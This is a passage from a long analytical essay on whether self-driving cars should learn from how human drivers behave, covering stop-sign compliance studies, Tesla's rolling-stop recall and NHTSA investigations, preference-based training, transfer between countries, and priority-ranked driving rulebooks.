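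The measured rate also depends on how a study defines a stop. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a blog's digest of the research, mentions a study that counted a stop as complete only if the car stood still for 2 seconds, which is longer than the law requires. No single percentage describes how often drivers stop completely, but in both states a large share didn't.

Drivers are much more likely to stop when other vehicles are at the junction. The same digest cites a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer, in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were present, and a 1981 study by Mounce, which found that drivers mostly stop when there is a lot of conflicting traffic. Some of those drivers would have had to stop for the traffic anyway, so not every full stop shows obedience to the sign.

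*Compliance with Legal Regulations*, an older study of Californian stop signs, separates compliance from conformity because someone at the roadside can see that a driver's behaviour conforms to the rule but can't see whether the rule is why she stopped. Drivers who rolled through probably knew the rule, since California gave everyone taking the driving test a summary of the traffic code that included the instruction to come to a full stop in three different paragraphs.

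Drivers treat red lights very differently from stop signs. In the Colorado study, the red-light violation rate was 1.7%. If that figure includes cars that arrived on green, the rate among drivers who faced a red light is higher, but it's probably still far below the rate at stop signs. A red light usually means someone else has a green one, whereas a stop sign applies even when the junction is empty.

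How often drivers speed depends on the road. The UK Department for Transport measures speeding with automatic counters at places where nothing forces drivers to slow down. In 2023, about 45% of cars on motorways were over the limit, and about the same share on 30 mph roads. On single carriageways with the national limit of 60 mph, it was about 10%. Many of those roads are narrow or winding, so most people may not want to go faster than the limit.

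An IRL method applied to the Connecticut drivers would give stopping at a stop sign a negative weight, as in the invented example earlier, and a policy that copied them would roll through most of the time. One well-known case only appears to be an example of this.

### A rolling stop that engineers programmed

In October 2020, Tesla released software that made some of its cars roll through stop signs on purpose. The software was a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Tesla described the function to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a document published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car would pass a stop sign without stopping only if seven conditions held:

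1. The function was on in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour (9 kilometres an hour).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a good enough view on its approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

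If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla's engineers wrote these conditions themselves, presumably after noticing how people drive. No learner inferred the habit from recordings. The list also shows that the engineers thought a stop sign was for preventing crashes, since conditions 4 to 6 keep the part of the rule that does this and drop the requirement to stop when nobody else is there. The self-play policy for Tartu ended up with a similar division, although its developers hadn't planned one.

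Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss its rolling-stop function and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update in February was to switch the function off. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, which overstates Tesla's initiative given the two meetings.

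According to the recall report, entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function in the fifteen months after its release. The report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made, so nobody can calculate a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

Engineers had programmed the rolling stop as a separate function, so they could remove it with one update. A behavior that a neural network learned from recordings is harder to remove because no particular line of code contains it.

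### When the training data rolls through too

Tesla later replaced much of its hand-written driving software with a network trained on human driving. According to its release notes, version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, uses a single neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, in place of more than 300,000 lines of code.

According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), the company chose clips by having human labellers grade recordings of customers' driving, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. The network therefore learned from driving that somebody had approved of rather than from whatever drivers did. Isaacson also writes that the great majority of people creep through stop signs instead of stopping.

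This creates a problem for anyone who trains a car by imitation. Suppose a company collects 1,000 clips of drivers at stop signs, and the drivers behave like those in Connecticut. About 240 clips show a full stop and 760 don't. A network that copies them all will stop fully about a quarter of the time. To make full stops 99% of the training data, the company must keep the 240 clips that show them and throw away all but two or three of the others.

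Even that may not be enough, because many of the remaining drivers stopped for another car. A network trained on them could learn to stop for traffic and still roll through an empty junction. The company would have to look specifically for clips of drivers who stopped with nobody around, which are the rarest of all. Or it could write a rule that the car must stop, as it did before.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how the company balanced its clips, so the public record can't show whether its cars learned bad habits from human drivers. The regulator's newer investigation doesn't answer that question either.

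### The 2025 investigation

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports concern two kinds of violation.

In the first, cars went through red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report describe a car failing to stay stopped, stop fully, or detect and display the correct signal. Six more reports describe crashes after a car entered a junction on red. In at least some of these incidents, the car had apparently stopped completely and then set off again while the light was still red. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there.

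In the second, cars moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some did so during or after a turn, some crossed a double yellow line while going straight, and some tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. The regulator counted 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this kind. It also listed cases where cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight.

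The opening document doesn't attribute any of these violations to imitation, which looks like a poor explanation for most of them. People rarely run red lights, and very few stop at one, wait, and then drive into the junction before it changes. Complaints that the car displayed the wrong signal suggest that it sometimes misread the light, and a car that misreads a light can run it no matter how strongly it was trained to stop.

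In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking it to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). The regulator asked how the software had classified the signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the software had planned to do. By then the regulator had 62 complaints and had added railway crossings to the list of violations.

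These reports of driving in the oncoming lane are only weak evidence that learners fail on conventions, even though keeping right is the purest convention on the road. The cars evidently keep right nearly all the time, and several of the reported violations ended in crashes, which would also count as failures on the shared preference. The reports also lack a comparable count of careless driving that broke no law. And drivers are probably much more likely to complain about a car that heads into oncoming traffic than about one that rolls a stop sign, which they may do themselves.

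The investigation was apparently still at its first stage a year later. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) lists it separately from an older investigation into crashes in fog and glare, which the regulator escalated in March 2026. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to mid-October 2026 and includes no escalation or recall for the traffic-law investigation.

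Speeding has also come up in a separate file on Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers with no one supervising from the driver's seat. Shortly after the service started in Austin, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reported that the regulator was asking about videos of one car allegedly in the wrong lane and another allegedly speeding. On 9 October 2026, the regulator opened a file on a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The file isn't yet an investigation, and Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) explains that the regulator has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

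If the allegation is true, the cars may have learned to speed from people, or engineers may have allowed them to exceed limits by some margin. The cars may also have failed to detect the sign or to register that the school-zone limit was in force at that hour. Only the first explanation would involve copying what drivers do, and the petition file doesn't establish any of them.

### People want a more careful car than they think

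The Tesla documents show what regulators will accept but contain very little about what drivers want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues asked drivers, to test the common assumption that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and defensive drivers want defensive ones.

Fifteen people first drove through traffic scenarios in a simulator. Later they rode as passengers in a simulated autonomous car that drove in different styles. One style was aggressive, one was defensive, and one reproduced the participant's own driving.

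The participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, although they tended to drive more aggressively than that.

A learner trained on accurate records of these people's driving would still have inferred the wrong style for their car. The study also found that preferences varied with the scenario, so making the car more cautious by the same amount in every scenario wouldn't have matched what they wanted either.

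Fifteen people is a small sample, and a simulator removes the danger of driving fast and any real need to arrive on time. The participants also drove in one part of the study and rode as passengers in the other. A passenger can't tell what the car is about to do and can't brake, so a following distance that feels comfortable to a driver may alarm the same person as a passenger. People might want to be driven more carefully without wishing that they drove more carefully themselves.

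### Asking for judgements

If driving is a poor guide to what people endorse, a learner can collect their judgements instead. The usual way is to show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. The learner then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is again the total reward of a trajectory. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories, but the data now come from someone judging the driving, who may not be the person who did it.

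That can reverse the result. In Connecticut, 76% of drivers failed to stop fully, so a learner that treats this as a choice between two options would put not stopping ahead by ln(76/24), or about 1.15 points. Suppose we now show the same drivers both options on video and 90% of them say that the full stop is better. Stopping would then be ahead by ln(90/10), or 2.20 points. (The 90% is invented, as nobody seems to have run this test.)

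Judgements can also cover situations that recordings rarely contain. To separate a convention from the preference behind it, a researcher can simulate a head-on emergency and ask people what the car should do, or ask a British driver which side a car should keep to in France.

But a full stop takes the driver a few seconds and may make them late, while the person judging the video loses nothing by recommending it. People may also give the answer that sounds responsible.

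Some developers already combine copied driving with explicit judgements. Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, argue that imitation fails to distinguish safe trajectories from ones that look human but are potentially unsafe. Their system first learns from a mixture of similarity to human driving and rule-based safety scores. It then trains further on pairs of trajectories, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. For each pair, DPO minimizes

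L = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(τ⁺)/π₀(τ⁺)) − ln(π(τ⁻)/π₀(τ⁻)) ] )

Here τ⁺ is the better trajectory and τ⁻ is the worse one. The policy being trained is π, the policy it started from is π₀, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the better trajectory and lowers that of the worse one, relative to π₀. The number β controls how close π stays to π₀.

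Suppose the starting policy copies people and makes a rolling stop 75% of the time, and judges prefer the full stop in 90% of comparisons. If those are the only two options and β is 1, the best policy stops fully 75% of the time. If β is 0.5, it stops fully 96% of the time. An engineer chooses β, so the same recordings and judgements can produce cars that drive quite differently.

DriveDPO scored 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned trajectories against recorded scenes. The "preference" in the method's name is a little misleading, because the judgements come from a formula. NAVSIM's standard score covers at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. It has no term for stop signs, so a car that rolls through an empty junction loses no points and may gain a little for progress. Part of the system's caution comes from its designers,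 as with Syed and Schapire's learner.

Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 clips of rare and difficult situations, for which human raters scored possible trajectories. Its main measure compares a system's plan with those ratings instead of treating what the recorded driver did as the right answer. The results therefore depend on who the raters are, and a few people trained to judge driving may care about different things from the public.

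### A taste for convenience, or a lapse?

The violation rates could mean that drivers value a few seconds more than strict obedience at an empty junction, and so want to roll through. They could also mean that drivers roll through without thinking and would reject doing so if they thought about it. A general proof about biased agents shows that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is right, but some of the evidence favours one or the other.

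Drivers roll through stop signs less often when other cars are around, which suggests they do it for convenience, to save time when stopping isn't useful. If the cause were inattention, other traffic should make little difference. According to one study in the blog's digest, behaviour at stop signs reflects decisions about risk more than adherence to the law. British speeding looks similar, since it is common on wide, straight motorways and much rarer on country roads where going faster would be unpleasant.

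Survey results support the other reading, at least for some rules. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Traffic Safety Culture Index*, a regular survey of American drivers, roughly a quarter to a third of respondents admit that in the past month they drove through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. Yet a large majority call this very dangerous. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have done something they consider very dangerous. The gap is smaller for speeding on freeways. About half admit to going 15 miles an hour over the limit, and respondents consider it less dangerous.

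Basu's participants don't fit either reading neatly, because they believed that they already drove in the style they preferred. They weren't knowingly driving more aggressively than they thought right, so showing them their own recordings might have changed how they drove. Another driver might know that she speeds and enjoy it, but a recording of her driving could look the same as theirs.

A third possibility is that drivers' actions and their stated views both reflect what they want. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 drivers, rolling through stop signs gives a driver 1 point a week in saved time but causes 1.5 points of danger and worry, spread evenly over all the drivers. Each driver gains by rolling through, because her own share of the harm she causes is only 0.0015 points. But if everyone does it, each driver gains 1 point and loses 1.5. Every driver would therefore roll through, even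 though all of them would be better off if the police prevented everyone from doing it.

A learner that watched the town's drivers would conclude that they want to roll through stop signs, but if it asked them to vote on the rule, it would conclude that they want everyone to stop. Both conclusions would be partly right. Stopping isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because each driver does better by breaking the rule even when all the others follow it.

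Researchers could learn more about what drivers endorse by letting them choose a car's habits in advance and live with the resulting delay. Tesla's recalled function came close to this, since it worked only in cars with the setting on. The share of owners who deliberately chose it would be better evidence than footage from a junction camera, but the recall report doesn't give that figure.

### What the car owes other people

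Neither reading is enough to decide what the car should do, because people outside the car have preferences too. A driver who rolls through a stop sign saves time, but people crossing the street bear part of the risk. Bicycle Colorado points out that dangerous driving disproportionately harms cyclists and pedestrians. A policy trained only on how drivers behave, or on what they say they want, leaves out the preferences of the people they put at risk.

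Tesla's seven conditions allowed the car to roll through only when it detected nobody nearby, so they don't protect the person in most danger, the one it has failed to detect. A full stop gives the car more time to detect her and gives her more time to get out of the way. That seems worth a few seconds, even if most drivers wouldn't accept the delay. A mistake in software can also endanger more people than one driver's mistake. A driver who misjudges whether junctions are empty endangers people on her own routes, but an update with the same flaw affects every car that installs it.

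The best argument for copying human drivers is that other drivers expect it. Someone following a car that always stops fully may be surprised and hit it from behind. This is a reason to brake early and smoothly, but it hardly justifies a rolling stop, since the driver behind is supposed to leave enough room.

The argument is stronger for speeding. If a car keeps to the limit on a highway where everyone else is going 15 miles an hour faster, other vehicles will come up behind it and change lanes to pass. It may be reasonable to let the car go a little faster, if only to protect the people around it, though it could also stay in the slow lane. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply in a school zone, because the limit is there to protect children on foot, who don't benefit from a car keeping up with traffic.

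## Moving a driving system to another country

A car that copies the drivers around it picks up their habits, which may be wrong in another country. Moving a trained system abroad therefore tests what it learned. A preference that nearly everyone shares should still hold after the move, but a convention may reverse, as in the earlier comparison of British and American traffic.

The results of such a test are easy to misread. Suppose a policy trained in Boston keeps right in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and hits an oncoming car. It followed the wrong convention, but the crash statistics make it look as if it hasn't learned to avoid collisions. To tell these two problems apart, a researcher would have to change only the side of the road people drive on. That's impossible on a real street, but it can be done in a simulator by mirroring the map.

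### A Boston driver in Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used behavioural cloning to train one policy on 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore, then tested both policies in both cities. They counted a drive as a success if the car came within 2 metres of its goal in time, even if it had hit something, so the success rates don't measure how often the cars crashed.

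The team then flipped the foreign city's map, so that its traffic ran on the side the policy was used to.

| Cloned policy | Success at home | Success abroad | Success abroad, map mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Trained in Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

The Boston policy lost 13.5 percentage points when it was moved to Singapore, and mirroring the map recovered only 1.7 of them. The Singapore policy lost 18.8 points, of which mirroring recovered 1.5. So the side of the road people drive on explains little of the loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in road layout, junctions, lane widths and traffic density.

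The failures in Singapore support the same conclusion. The car failed and left the road at some point in 36% of drives, ran out of time in 20.5%, and failed and hit another vehicle in only 3.9%. Drivers in both cities want to stay on the road, but cloning had taught the policy steering that suited Boston's lanes, and that steering stopped working in Singapore, where many lanes are narrower.

The convention did cause some crashes. In one Singapore scene, two cars driven by the Boston policy approach each other, both drift to their right, and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. Results on the mirrored map may also understate the problem, because the test scenes are short and, as in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the cars nearly always start on the correct side. A longer drive with more turns would give a car more chances to pick the wrong lane.

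### What a map can replace

Companies usually deal with a new city by recording people driving there. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy could adapt without any such recordings. Their method, NOMAD, has three steps:

1. Clone human driving in the source city.
2. Build a simulator of the new city from its lane map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Software places each car in a lane, facing the way traffic runs there, and picks a goal further along.
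3. Train the cloned policy in this simulator by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what it did originally.

The penalty works like the anchor that Cornelisse and colleagues used, except that this anchor comes from a different city than the one the system is moving to. The reward adds 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 each for hitting something and for leaving the road.

After this training, the Boston policy succeeded in 87% to 94% of Singapore drives, depending on which saved version the team tested. A policy cloned from Singapore drivers succeeded in only 55%. On average, failed drives in which the car left the road fell from 36% to 0.9% of all drives, and failed drives with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Results for moving a policy from Singapore to Boston improved nearly as much.

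The reward has no term for keeping left. The car learned to keep left because its goals were on the left and the other cars started there, so drifting right meant missing the goal or meeting oncoming traffic. It got the side of the road from the map, as in GIGAFLOW, and its aversion to collisions from the engineers, without watching people in Singapore.

To test whether the Boston driving data helped, Wang and colleagues trained another policy from scratch in the Singapore simulator, without any human driving data. It reached its goal about 99% of the time, but its driving looked less human, with a realism score of 0.65 to 0.70 compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. Much of the difference was in measures of motion such as speed and acceleration, so something about how Bostonians handle a car seems to be useful in Singapore too. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that a preference carried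 over, since people in both places presumably dislike being thrown about, but it could equally reflect how cars respond and how people physically work the pedals.

The map also helped to prevent the clash of conventions that Lerer and Peysakhovich saw when they mixed cars from different training runs. Wang and colleagues trained five policies for each move, and performance barely changed when they paired these with one another. At one point in training, for example, cars succeeded in 92.7% of Singapore drives whether their partners came from the same run or a different one. The team credits the shared anchor, but the map's lane directions must have helped too, because they ruled out the largest disagreement in advance.

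NOMAD used a little local information beyond the map. The map data lacked posted speed limits, so NOMAD estimated them from the fastest recorded car in each scene. It also fitted the traffic density to recordings. This is a small qualification, because a city could supply both figures without recording anyone's trajectory.

Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things that a map alone captures poorly. A map doesn't show, for example, who usually backs up when two cars meet in an alley. Training with local demonstrations improved on NOMAD only modestly, but the realism measure may miss some of what local drivers could teach, because it detects a flash of the headlights or a wave only through its effect on how the cars move. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, NOMAD's success rate fell, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its cars had learned to expect a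 give-and-take that recorded drivers don't provide.

### A company that crossed the Atlantic

Wayve, a London company, has made a similar move with real cars. It had tested its software in Britain since 2018 and began driving in California in October 2024. According to an announcement published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, the software doesn't rely on high-definition maps or engineering for specific places. If so, it would have to learn which side of the road to drive on mostly from recorded driving.

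The figures come from Wayve itself, which claims in a statement quoted by The Daily Upside's *Nvidia and SoftBank-Backed Self-Driving Startup Races Toward Market* that 500 hours of additional American data, collected over eight weeks, were enough for its system to adapt to US roads, signs, laws and driving behaviour, "approaching UK-equivalent performance". UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025) makes the stronger claim that performance was equivalent to that in the British tests. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that pass rates in the company's tests rose significantly as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours.

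Five hundred hours is a thousand times the half hour that made a large difference to Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated cars, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Wayve's system had to learn American signs and road markings from camera images, while the simulated cars were given the positions of everything around them. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says the system adapted quickly to driving on the other side of the road. None of these reports gives the share of the 500 hours this took, or how often the car strayed into the wrong lane while learning. The system probably learned which side to drive on easily, because every recording shows it.

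Wayve now claims to have driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without tuning its software for any of them. However, its training data come from over 70 countries, so the system had probably seen plenty of driving on both sides of the road before it reached most of those cities. Repeating the 2024 test would require a country with a driving convention missing from the data. Wang and colleagues, citing Wayve's own account, conclude that such a system still needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different.

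### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

Which side of the road people drive on is easy to describe, but the gaps they leave and how often they change lanes vary between places in ways nobody writes down. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method meant to learn these local habits from very little local data by also using data from a country that has plenty.

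The study measures driving culture in several ways:

- the distributions of speed and acceleration, along the road and across it
- the share of recorded drives that include a lane change
- driving style, found by ranking drivers on speed and acceleration and splitting them into conservative, moderate and aggressive thirds
- time to collision with vehicles in eight directions.

It also lists compliance with regulations but gives no way of measuring it. The recordings come from highways in Germany (the highD collection again), China and the United States.

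The method resembles Abbeel and Ng's, except that a neural network learns the feature totals, 12 in all, without a hand-made list of features. The study calls these totals the driving *archetype* and writes them as Ψ. The value of an action is again a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = w₁Ψ₁(s, a) + w₂Ψ₂(s, a) + … + w₁₂Ψ₁₂(s, a)

The 12 weights represent the driving culture. The researchers first set every weight to 1 and trained the network on all the German data. Then they froze the network and adjusted only these 12 weights to fit a small sample of Chinese or American driving. Fitting 12 numbers takes far less data than training a whole network, so they used only 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data.

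The table gives the error in the distribution of times to collision, in seconds. The comparison model is an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences, which the researchers trained only on local data.

| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model, weights refitted | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| LSTM with 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| LSTM with 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |

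Refitting the weights clearly helped on this measure. The comparison with the LSTM is harder to interpret because the two models differ in design as well as data. A fairer test of how much the German data contributed would train the same design from scratch on the local data. The study's headline 98.67% cut in the need for local data is simply 100% minus 1.33%.

The reported errors in forward acceleration for one Chinese example and one American example are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. In the American driving-style test, the unchanged German model had a slightly lower acceleration error than the refitted one (0.40 against 0.46).

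### A split made in advance

The researchers assumed that the archetype captures what drivers everywhere have in common and that the weights capture what differs. Because they didn't find this division in the data, it doesn't strongly support the idea that shared and cultural preferences are separable. Whatever the network learned from Germans was treated as common to all drivers, including anything peculiar to Germans, and whatever the 12 weights could absorb was treated as Chinese or American culture.

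The German data don't even determine the 12 parts. With every weight at 1, only their sum affects the model's predictions. In a smaller version with two parts, the network could represent an action worth 10 points as 4 + 6 or as 9 + 1, and both would fit German driving equally well. If the Chinese weights then come out as 2 and 1, the same action is worth 14 points under the first split and 19 under the second. What counts as common therefore depends partly on chance during training. Learning an archetype separately in each country and comparing the results would be a better test of whether a common one exists.

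The experiment also provides little evidence about pure conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. People in all three countries drive on the right. Even if people in one of them drove on the left, the model couldn't represent that convention, because its inputs are the car's speed, its acceleration and the times to collision, and don't include the lane.

The study also doesn't show that a shared concern for safety carries over. It describes the times to collision as safety preferences, and the German ones transferred badly until the researchers refitted the weights. But these times seem to measure how crowded the road is more than how much drivers fear a crash, so the poor transfer is weak evidence that caution is cultural. The Chinese times cluster around 12 and 30 seconds, and a driver 12 seconds from a collision has plenty of time to brake. The formula also uses the size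 of the speed difference without its direction, so a car pulling away counts the same as one closing in.

Crowding may also explain much of the apparent cultural difference. German speeds mostly lay between 15 and 45 metres per second, while Chinese and American speeds lay between 0 and 25. The most conservative third of Chinese drivers averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 kilometres an hour, which is the speed of a traffic jam, where a German would drive the same way. The Chinese recordings come from a dataset whose developers applied it to traffic-jam driving systems. To find a cultural difference, one would have to compare drivers in equally dense traffic.

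### Reading local habits from the cars nearby

A map, 500 hours of recordings and 1.33% of a dataset must all be ready before the car starts driving. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* instead proposes a car that infers local habits from the traffic around it. The car has an incentive to copy nearby drivers when they all behave the same way, but acts independently when their behavior differs.

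The car starts with an ordinary reward function, which Landolfi and Dragan fitted by IRL to driving in a simulator. At each moment it maximizes

own reward − β × Σ (distance from the group's average) / (the group's variance)

The sum runs over several features of movement, such as speed and heading, and over three groups of cars: those that have passed through the car's current position, those in its lane and those near it on the road. The variance measures how much the cars in a group differ on a feature, and β sets how much weight the car gives to moving like the others.

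Suppose three nearby cars travel at 30, 31 and 32 metres per second. Their average is 31 and their variance is 1, so a car that plans to drive at 28 loses 3 points if β is 1. If the three travel at 25, 31 and 37, the average is the same but the variance is 36, and the car loses only 0.08 points. The car therefore adapts to the average speed of nearby traffic only when the other cars drive at similar speeds.

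The researchers tried this in four simulated scenes. In the first, the car's sensors miss a stalled vehicle, but the car avoids a crash by swerving where the cars ahead did. In the second, it follows the other cars into the right lane to make way for an ambulance, although it has no rule about ambulances. In the third, it speeds up because the other cars are exceeding the limit, though it never quite matches their speed. In the fourth, it follows three cars off the highway when it should have gone straight on.

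A pure copying rule can't distinguish these cases. The swerve prevents harm, moving over for an ambulance follows a local rule, speeding breaks the law, and the exit is a coincidence, but the system detects only that the cars are doing the same thing. This makes the method useful abroad, since it can pick up a rule that no engineer thought to include, but it can pick up illegal habits in the same way. A car that learned this way in Connecticut might roll through stop signs whenever the cars ahead did.

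Landolfi and Dragan asked people whether they would accept such mistakes. Participants watched videos of the four scenes, once with the copying car and once with an ordinary one, and rated how safe, embarrassed or frustrated they would feel. They rated the copying car higher overall, but not in the scene with the wrong exit. The copying car had been the only one to avoid a crash, so the researchers ran a second study without the stalled vehicle. In that study, 83% of participants still preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it.

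The reported statistics imply that each study had only 12 participants, so these percentages represent about 10 and 11 people. The participants also saw scenes in which the copying car usually did well. In real traffic, its success would depend on how often drivers agree for a good reason rather than by chance. One participant wanted to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the copying one, much like a driver in the hypothetical town who gains by rolling through stop signs but wants everyone else to stop.

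Agreement among other drivers is also good evidence only while they decide independently. If half the cars on a road run this software, a few of them following one driver's mistake will look like a consensus, making the next car even more likely to copy it. The paper doesn't test this. It presents the method as a temporary aid while most drivers are still human, and warns that a car that monitors enough features will always find something to follow.

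### Rules in order of priority

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving company nuTonomy instead write down what the car should do as a list of rules in order of importance.

A rule here is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above 45 kilometres an hour. A rule against harming people could measure the energy a crash transfers to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as possible.

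A *rulebook* is a set of such rules ranked by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, B violates some higher-ranked rule more than A does. When every rule has its own rank, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie.

In the simplest example, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is going too fast to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double line into an empty lane.

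| Rule, most important first | Stay in lane | Cross the double line |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collide | violated | kept |
| Don't cross the double line | kept | violated |

The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions comes first. A weighted sum could get this wrong, since a learner that has seen nobody break either rule may weight them equally, as in the earlier example with invented compliance rates. The rulebook avoids this problem only because somebody has already decided which rule matters more.

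The design deliberately separates shared rules from local ones. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook for rules that hold everywhere, with regional rulebooks for matters such as which side of the road to drive on. Engineers write the highest-priority rules by hand. The car can learn some lower-priority rules from data, such as how much clearance local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. The order of the lower-priority rules can also vary. In one experiment, a car overtaking a stationary vehicle crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping, and passed closely within its lane when the ranking was reversed.

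At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. The paper estimates that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Can bad data make the car unsafe?

A system that learns from local drivers may learn from bad drivers or from recordings that someone has tampered with. Censi and colleagues say that if safety rules have the highest priority, the car can adapt without ever compromising safety, "not even with adversarial data".

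In a narrow sense they are right. If the car learns from thousands of recordings of drivers who pass parked vans with 10 centimetres to spare, it will start to pass vans that closely too. But if it predicts that a path will hit the van, it still ranks that path below any path it predicts is collision-free, even if the colliding path is closer to local habits. No amount of data about clearance can change that, because clearance only matters once the collision rule is satisfied.

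People leave more than 10 centimetres when passing a van because its door might open or a child might step out from behind it. Clearance protects against events a driver doesn't predict, so a car that has learned to do without it is less safe, even if it never plans a path that hits anything.

Scoring the probability of a collision doesn't solve this. Every journey carries some risk, so if the slightest reduction in risk outranks every lower rule, the car should never drive. The designers therefore have to treat small enough risks as zero. Much of the remaining caution then depends on the lower rules, including the clearance that the bad recordings changed. A better defence would be to write a minimum clearance into the safety rules and let local data increase it but not reduce it. The car might then get stuck in a city where everyone passes closer than that, which seems acceptable.

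Conventions cause a deeper problem, because drivers depend on them to stay safe. A car with the wrong regional rulebook would drive on the wrong side of the road, and its rule against collisions would take effect only when it was already facing oncoming traffic. An engineer would presumably notice that mistake in the first minute, but mistakes about informal habits are easier to miss. If a car learns from bad recordings that oncoming drivers always give way at a narrow bridge, it will plan to go first and predict no collision, and no rule will block the plan until the other driver fails to stop. The ranking protects how the car compares outcomes, not how it predicts them. Wrong predictions probably also explain why Cornelisse and Vinitsky's self-play cars crashed so often among recorded drivers.

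The top of the list also depends partly on convention. Censi and colleagues also test a case where every option ends in a crash. Their car is driving at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards it. One is driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is driving correctly in the opposite lane. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs nearly 13 metres to stop and will hit one of them.

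If the rulebook treats all collisions the same, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. A person who only wanted to avoid getting hurt would probably swerve. The second rulebook leads to the harder crash because somebody else would be legally at fault for it, and legal fault depends on which lane belongs to whom.

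The paper argues that national or global regulations, not engineers, should settle such questions by setting the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability after an informed public debate. It treats everything except human safety itself as open to discussion. If countries set different priorities, a car crossing a border might have to change how it ranks possible collisions, as well as which side of the road it drives on.

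## Whether behaviour can tell a value from a mistake or a habit

The engineers at nuTonomy decided themselves which rules matter most. Inferring drivers' priorities from recordings also requires a judgement about how good the drivers were at getting what they wanted. A driver who speeds may love speed, but she may also not realise how dangerous it is, or be speeding out of habit.

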